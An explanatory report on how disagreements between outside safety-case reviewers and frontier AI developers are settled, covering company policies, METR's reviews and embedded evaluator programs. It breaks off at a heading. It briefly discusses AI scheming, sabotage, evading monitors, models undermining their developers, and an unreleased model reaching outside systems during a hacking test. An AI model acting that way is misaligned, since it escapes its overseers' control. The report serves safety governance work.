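# Settling Unresolved Objections Between Safety Case Reviewers and Frontier AI Developers

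## Safety cases, their reviewers, and how disagreements arise

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now write safety cases for railways, petrochemical plants, military equipment and driverless cars. Since about 2024, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been adopting the method to show that new models are safe to release.

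A reviewer is a person or body outside the team that wrote the safety case who examines its argument and reports on it. When a reviewer finds a gap in the argument, the developer may fill it or explain why it isn't a gap, and that may resolve the matter. If it doesn't, someone has to settle the disagreement, and for frontier AI there is no agreement on who that should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus even on how developers should disclose the results of outside assessments or act on them.

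### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A small example shows how the parts fit. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model and has to rule out that it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The top claim might read: "Under this release, the model gives a person without laboratory training no material help in making a biological weapon." Three supporting claims could sit beneath it:

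- The developer's tests cover the steps at which amateurs usually fail.
- Amateurs who used the model did no better on those steps than amateurs who used a search engine.
- Nobody will be able to make the model much better at this, cheaply, in the year after release.

Each supporting claim needs its own evidence: a record of how experts chose the steps, the results of the trial, and a forecast of what better prompting and tools could add.

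The top claim is unsupported if any one of the three is missing. A reviewer can therefore challenge the safety case without arguing that the model is dangerous, by showing that a specific claim is false or that the developer has not shown it to be true. An objection is a written statement to that effect, and it is unresolved if the reviewer still holds it after the developer has answered.

Buhl and colleagues also give an example of a precise objective, in which a risk is unacceptable if, in any year, the system has a chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope includes an allowance for later improvements to the model, and the developer has to write a new case once the improvements use it up. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't.

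No developer can yet make a safety case well. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, report that researchers do not know how to word the top claim, how to quantify their confidence in it, or how far to rely on tests of what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI researchers have mostly written about arguments a developer makes at the end to justify a release, whereas in aviation the safety case grows with the aircraft from design to scrapping. If they are right, objections can arise at any point in a model's life, and a procedure for settling them needs to be available before the week of launch.

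### Who writes, who reviews, who acts

The developer writes the safety case. In the internal process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a dedicated team drafts it, a separate review team inside the company evaluates it, and senior management makes the decision. Where a nuclear plant needs a license, the regulator must approve the safety case first, so it is both reviewer and decision-maker. The AI Security Institute's researchers diagram the process as a path from the writer to a "red team" (people whose job is to attack the argument) to the decision-maker, with an arrow back to the writer whenever someone rejects the case. The diagram doesn't show what happens when the writer thinks the red team is wrong.

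Frontier AI has few outside reviewers, and developers give them very different terms. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several sections of the Risk Reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes about its own systems. These reports serve the same purpose as a safety case. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published a review of another section of the same report after seeing extensive private data.

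For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside researchers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

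### What "deployment" covers

Most procedures address whether a developer may deploy a model, which can mean at least three different things. The developer can use the model internally, such as to write code or run experiments. It can give customers access through an interface while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Or it can release the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, after which anyone can run and alter the model. The developer can't recall weights that other people have already copied, whereas it can shut an interface or tighten its filters overnight.

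*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that internal use is the mildest form of deployment. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and they can give internal systems permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching new training runs. The scale of internal use also matters. DeepMind wrote that its safety case applied to "internal deployment", and its reviewers pointed out that this could mean a research group or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

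Legal definitions of "deploy" differ. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, defines it as making a model available to a third party and treats internal use separately. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment big enough to call for a fresh risk assessment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases lawyers could read "deploy" more broadly than public release. A successful objection to "deployment" may therefore leave the model running inside the company, so the reviewer has to specify which act they object to.

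### Four kinds of disagreement

Many disputes are about facts, such as what the tests show or whether a premise is true. DeepMind's safety case rests partly on the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight already stops people from causing it. The outside reviewers answered with counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad code change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. DeepMind's argument is about sabotage, so the examples don't refute it outright, but they do undercut the supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

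A narrower factual dispute arose over Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast, and Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

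People who know the subject and can see the data have the best claim to decide questions like these, and a new test can change minds, though it may not do so quickly. METR wrote that much of the private evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

Reviewers may also accept a developer's conclusion but object that the developer hasn't given enough evidence for it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but did not accept that Anthropic had shown this. The report relied on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size and framing, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably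 have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Sometimes a reviewer can't get evidence that may exist. DeepMind's reviewers had no hazard analysis and no description of what the "system" included (the bare model, or the model with its tools and memory), and they didn't know whether the company had produced either. A developer can have decent reasons to refuse access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that rigorous assessment may need access to training data or a model's inner workings, which raises security concerns.

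Settling this kind of dispute takes someone with the power to order disclosure, perhaps in confidence, or a rule about which side loses when the evidence is absent. More expertise won't settle it. Under the presumption that Buhl and colleagues start from, the developer loses even if nobody has found the model dangerous. The drawback, as the METR review shows, is that this rule could hold back a model that the reviewer believes is safe.

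Reviewers and developers can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose they agree on all the facts, including a one-in-a-million chance per year that a release leads to an event killing 1,000 people. That is ten times the limit in the illustration from Buhl and colleagues. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The risk here averages one death every thousand years, so a popular and useful model would probably pass that test despite exceeding the limit.

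Experts can estimate how large a risk is, but they have no more say than anyone else in whether it is worth taking when most of the people who bear it are outside the company. DeepMind has made a similar point. Its safety case left "severe harm" undefined, and in other work the company wrote that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is for society to judge. The reviewers replied that society had reached no consensus and that DeepMind still had to say what scale of harm its argument covered. They chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

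*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety thresholds in the United States have largely come from deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that AI technologists are now trying to set their own thresholds alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. This is good evidence that experts distrust companies to set their own thresholds, but weaker evidence for public control, since a third party can be another panel of experts. Legislatures can also delegate the decision to experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private reviewers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it, which is a value judgment unless government regulations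 define the standard precisely.

The last kind of dispute is about what a rule means. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements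 can be true. Two people could agree on every measurement here and still disagree about whether the threshold was met, because only one of them counts forecasts.

Statutes can be ambiguous too. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that legislators left key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. Courts have the authority to settle what a statute means, whereas a company interprets its own policy until a law makes that policy binding. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A dispute over the word "expect" could then go before a judge.

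A single disagreement often mixes different kinds of questions. Whether Anthropic's speedup was 1.97 or 2.1 is a question of fact, whether a forecast counts is a question about the rule, and whether a doubling is the right point to worry is a question about acceptable risk. A decision-maker who rules on all of them together will be judging some questions outside their competence.

### The questions a procedure must answer

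Any procedure for unresolved objections has to specify who decides, whether the same person decides all four kinds of objection, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Without a deadline for the decision, the developer gets its way by waiting if deployment goes ahead, and the reviewer does if deployment stops.

A process for settling these disagreements has to specify who may appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer whose model the Secretary of Commerce restricts can seek a quick hearing and then go to court. The summary lists no similar route for a reviewer who warns of an imminent catastrophe and fails to persuade the Secretary.

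An arrangement for settling these disagreements also has to specify what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

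## Who settles disagreements today: the developer, with outside reviewers advising

At the end of 2026, the company that wrote the safety case usually decides what to do about an objection to it. Outside reviewers give advice and can sometimes publish it, but the leading developers' policies don't require them to hold a model back while they argue with a reviewer. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would move part of the decision to government. For now, most of the existing procedure is in company policies and companies' agreements with individual reviewers.

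### OpenAI

The decision rules at the maker of ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. In each area OpenAI defines a "High" level, at which a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a "Critical" level, at which it creates a new kind of danger. A release decision then goes through these steps:

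1. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If it can't tell, it can ask for deeper work, including tests by outside evaluators.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which does much the same job as a safety case. They list the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
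4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Executives can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". An objection from inside the group therefore can't delay a release unless the chief executive or the board takes it up. The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but the framework sets no deadline for using it, and a member who loses the argument has no right to a board review.

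The directors' use of that power is limited from outside. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This rules out some reasons for overruling a reviewer, such as the revenue lost to a delay, but it doesn't give the reviewer anyone to complain to.

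Outside experts take part when the company invites them. The advisory group "may opt to" ask for an independent opinion, which becomes part of the evidence it weighs. OpenAI commits to outside tests only where it judges that a release warrants them and where good tests are available. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the group's recommendation, so the public might never learn that an executive had overruled it. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information.

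METR (2025) describes one such review from the reviewer's side. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran experiments to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain the model until it exceeded the danger thresholds. METR reviewed the method. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR made 17, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the advisory group. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. Because OpenAI was releasing the weights, a missed objection would have had unusually serious consequences.

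OpenAI also judges for itself when a model has reached a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, it rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It wrote that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, development at this level must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it sets the terms for resuming its own development.

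A company in this position can still be cautious. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. The company was also preparing a new version of the framework. That same month, there was a dispute about who does the assessing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

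### Anthropic

Anthropic's main review produces a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. Company experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment.

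They approve the report before sending it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Neither has to agree unless Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models already create similar risks, in which case both must approve. A second vote makes sense there, since a company can nearly always find a competitor that is behaving worse. In every other case, the procedure has no step for the board or the trust to confirm or reverse the decision, although a board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive.

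Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research institute, called the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model meets it, and the test is the same twofold acceleration of AI progress that the company and its critics argued about in the autumn of 2026. So if a reviewer believes that a model meets the condition and Anthropic disagrees, the company doesn't have to obtain the review.

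The trust offers a way around this. In April 2026 it gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested an outside review for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

When a full review takes place, Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days and explain any disagreement with the report's key claims. Reviewers may publish whatever they like apart from confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also give an opinion on whether the deletions in the public version hide anything that matters to their objections.

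The reviewer has no power over the decision. The rules on outside review don't require Anthropic to answer an objection, revise the report or delay anything. Reviewers also receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic says that it will try to finish outside reviews before the board and the trust do theirs, and that it may later require this. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but it doesn't examine whether the company's conclusions about safety were right.

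Disputes about the meaning of the policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic can also change the wording. After it rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the phrase about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean either that researchers were twice as productive or that AI capabilities improved twice as fast. In April Anthropic amended the text to specify the second meaning and published an explanation. The amendment resolved a real ambiguity. But the company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, each needing only the approval of its own board in consultation with the trust, so the exact wording behind a reviewer's objection may change.

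### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as it stood in 2025, likewise left the decision to the company. When a model reached one of the company's danger thresholds, a Google governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case never learned whether it had informed the decision to deploy. If it had not, even a successful objection to it could have had little effect on that decision.

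### What became of METR's objections

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of how these arrangements work when reviewer and developer disagree. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

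The next round concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written argument about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. The company determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote in its version log that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than the previous one, Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This meant that disagreements about the threshold didn't have to be settled before the report was written.

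Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 10, 2026, and METR examined an unredacted version dated the following day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places. On March 3 Anthropic sent METR a new version, which METR also reviewed. METR published both reviews on March 12, in effect keeping a public record of what Anthropic had undertaken to change. It wrote that it expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March text, and that it would publish another review if other changes affected its opinion.

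METR's May review of Anthropic's section on automated research also came in two versions, the second of which took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), kept the objection that Anthropic hadn't supported its conclusion, because the expected changes weren't enough to resolve it. No one had to rule on the objection. Readers could compare the two documents and decide for themselves, with the help of an appendix explaining how METR's review had changed.

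Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before these reviews. It had published the model's technical report by February 10, a month before METR's first review of the model and three months before the review of the research section. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers models that the company has already released, so a review of the report can't come before their release. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but its commitment to outside review applies to the Risk Reports.

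The delay did little harm in the dispute over automated research, because METR didn't dispute that the risk was low. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if a reviewer thought a model was dangerous. The company might well pause, since its policy leaves it free to and it says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it.

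### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic made such a pledge, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed by pledging employee-level access. The voluntary White House accord of September 29 provided for internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. These could form the basis of a procedure for settling disagreements, but the accord doesn't specify whether the committee must rule when the evaluator and the company disagree, or whether a release must wait for the ruling.

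OpenAI named its first four evaluators on November 16: the safety lab Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and METR. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

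Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a written process for handling disputes, which is rare in this field. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two sides disagree about access, deletions or other conditions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

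This path covers disputes about the conditions of the work, but not the most important disagreement, in which the evaluators conclude that OpenAI's tests miss something dangerous and OpenAI thinks otherwise. Still, the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse a release decision. The directors could therefore reverse a release because of Transluce's objection, but the agreement as Transluce describes it sets no deadline for acting and no duty to reply.

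The committee's role is especially important for models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If the worst finding concerns that model, the public will not learn of it, and the committee will be the only outside check. For released models, Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI may ask it to delete confidential material. Transluce can say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the deletions affected its conclusions.

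Apollo Research has a larger arrangement, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. This comes close to reviewing a safety case claim by claim, so Apollo's objections should be easy to identify. OpenAI is not allowed to request a deletion simply because a finding is unfavorable. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type and will set its own priorities within it.

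OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Software security researchers commonly accept a similar delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay suits findings that both sides accept, but when the developer denies that there is anything to fix, it only postpones when the public hears about the disagreement.

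Researchers who favor these programs saw the gap early. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo nonetheless joined OpenAI's pilot six weeks later, after securing a right it called essential, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right lets Apollo tell readers how far to trust its findings, but it doesn't require OpenAI to act on them.

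### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators often need a staff member to explain what evidence exists and where it is. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had chilled open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking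 out".

These accounts conflict on the motive but could both be partly true, since a researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid. Whichever is right, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and a reviewer who hears less will find fewer faults. Promises not to silence critics only partly address this. Anthropic, for instance, promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect those who report breaches of its policy. Neither promise specifies which confidential facts an employee may share with a visiting evaluator.

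Under the terms of OpenAI's November program, Apollo may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact. But when an objection depends on what staff have said and Apollo can't verify it another way, OpenAI decides whether the public sees the evidence.

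## Writing an objection that someone can rule on

Whoever settles an objection, whether a chief executive, a board or a judge, has to rely largely on what the reviewer wrote. A complaint that "the tests are unconvincing" is too vague to rule on. The reviewer has to name the disputed claim, explain what is wrong with it and say what would fix it. Safety engineers have methods for doing this, and a few reviewers of frontier AI have begun to use them.

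### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers call a doubt about a safety case a defeater, whether a reviewer or the developer raises it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain that a defeater can start as a note attached to one part of the argument, such as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific counterclaim, with its own argument and evidence.

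The method in their title, Assurance 2.0, comes from a 2020 manifesto of the same name by the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. The developer divides the top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Each division usually needs a "side-claim" explaining why the smaller claims are enough. In the bioweapon example from the start of this report, the side-claim would be that the three supporting claims cover every way the model could help an amateur. Under this method, the finished argument should be so well supported that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

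Every claim counts as true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it in the argument, including the top-level claim. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the claim normally stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a gap in the argument for safety doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. METR took this kind of position when it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very low risk but did not accept that Anthropic had shown it.

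Under these rules, a trivial defeater has the same logical effect as a fatal one until someone addresses it, so a decision-maker needs to know more than that a defeater exists.

### What the document should contain

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed published template. It draws on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should cover. The form has fields for the claim under attack, the reasoning and assumptions behind the attack, its severity, the expertise of whoever raised it, the part of the system it concerns, and any remaining risk. One sample card, for a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft, records that the sensors disagreed in poor visibility, that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, and that the proposed fix doesn't work on every airframe. The form is new, and nobody has yet studied how well reviewers and developers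 use it.

For a dispute that someone has to rule on, an objection needs five parts. The first is the claim, quoted exactly, with its place in the argument. The second is the way the reviewer attacks it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three ways. Suppose a developer claims, on the strength of a trial, that amateurs who used its model did no better at laboratory tasks than amateurs with a search engine. A reviewer could:

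- produce another trial in which the model's users did better, which is evidence that the claim is false (a "rebutting" defeater);
- point out that the developer's trial had only eight participants, so the evidence is weak ("undermining");
- accept the trial's results but note that participants had one afternoon, while a real attacker would have months, so the step from evidence to claim fails ("undercutting").

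The developer would need to answer these differently. A bigger trial would deal with the small sample but do nothing about the short afternoon.

The third part is severity. Reviewers should grade separately how much of the argument fails if the objection is right and how much harm could follow. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording both, along with the likelihood that the weakness is real, and allow either a matrix of severity against likelihood or an industry-specific scale. To grade potential harm, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case borrowed a method from the car industry, in which engineers consider how bad the harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and how easily someone could control it. DeepMind hadn't published such an assessment, so the reviewers made their own and put the case in the high-criticality range, partly because the model might be used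 across all of Google.

The fourth part is the reviewer's confidence, which should be stated separately from severity because a reviewer can be certain of a minor flaw and only suspect a disastrous one. The Defeater Card has no field for confidence. Finally, the reviewer should say what would close the objection, such as a test result, a missing document, narrower wording or a change to the system, precisely enough for a third person to check whether the developer has met the condition. It also helps to note whether the dispute is about facts, access to evidence, acceptable risk or the meaning of a rule, since that affects who is competent to settle it.

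### The objection to DeepMind's stealth premise

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that used Assurance 2.0 and took about four person-months. Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers, so the review is a good demonstration of the method but not an independent test of it.

DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic "situational awareness", meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are watching it. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The stealth requirement rests on the premise that ordinary oversight already stops employees from causing severe harm.

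The reviewers disputed that premise by citing the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading loss. Their report doesn't use the five-part form, so the severity and confidence entries here are inferences from what they wrote, and the last entry adapts fixes they proposed for closely related defeaters.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim attacked | "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" |
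| Way of attack | The claim is false: in both incidents one faulty change passed ordinary controls and did enormous damage, with no skilled concealment |
| Severity | High for the stealth requirement; the top claim could still rest on situational awareness. Potential harm is high |
| Reviewer's confidence | High that the claim is false as worded; lower that it is false of deliberate sabotage |
| What would close it | Wording that limits the claim to deliberate harm, and evidence of how well DeepMind's reviewers and monitors catch sabotage in realistic conditions |

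Setting the objection out this way exposes its weak points. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. But both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its claim to deliberate harm. The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in an appendix. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorized positions that cost it about €4.9 billion in 2008. That was deliberate and the loss was far above the threshold, although DeepMind could still argue that the trader was unusually good at hiding.

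The severity entry matters too, because the severity of one objection can depend on another. DeepMind needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so its conclusion could still hold without the stealth requirement if the model really lacked situational awareness. The reviewers thought the evidence for that was weak. Nine of the 11 tests were versions of one task, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file. A decision-maker who ruled on the two objections separately could decide that the conclusion survives each one and miss that together they leave it without support.

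The reviewers made two other objections to the same passage of the safety case. The first was to the evidence for the oversight claim. DeepMind labeled it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of assertion. The second was to the inference from people to models. The reviewers argued that AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter for oversight, since they work faster, produce more than people can check, and run as many copies that can fail in the same way. Each objection needs its own entry, because a reply that CrowdStrike was an accident might answer the objection about CrowdStrike but would not answer the other two.

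### How an objection ends

An objection can end in one of five ways:

- The developer accepts it and fixes the argument or the system. In Assurance 2.0 the defeater stays on file, marked "addressed", with a note on what changed.
- The reviewer withdraws it, usually because the developer has shown that it is mistaken. This too stays on file for anyone who later has the same doubt.
- The developer meets it with a condition on use. DeepMind had conceded that economic pressure might weaken its oversight of AI. The reviewers suggested limiting the safety case to settings with specified oversight, so that it would no longer apply if those safeguards were missing.
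- A named person accepts it as remaining risk, with reasons.
- It stays unresolved, because the reviewer still holds it and nobody with authority has ruled.

The fourth ending is the easiest to abuse. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a finished safety case to contain unrefuted defeaters only if someone has identified them as residual risks, and it calls for all but negligible risks to be eliminated. A "sentencing statement" may then justify deployment, but the paper doesn't specify who signs it. If the safety team can accept a risk on the company's behalf, it can turn any awkward objection into an accepted one. Recording who accepted the risk, when and why makes that harder, because others can later ask that person to explain.

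DeepMind's case lacks those details. The company listed several defeaters itself but wrote that it still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that it had accepted the risks, but they found no estimate of their size and no explanation of why they were acceptable.

### Putting a number on confidence

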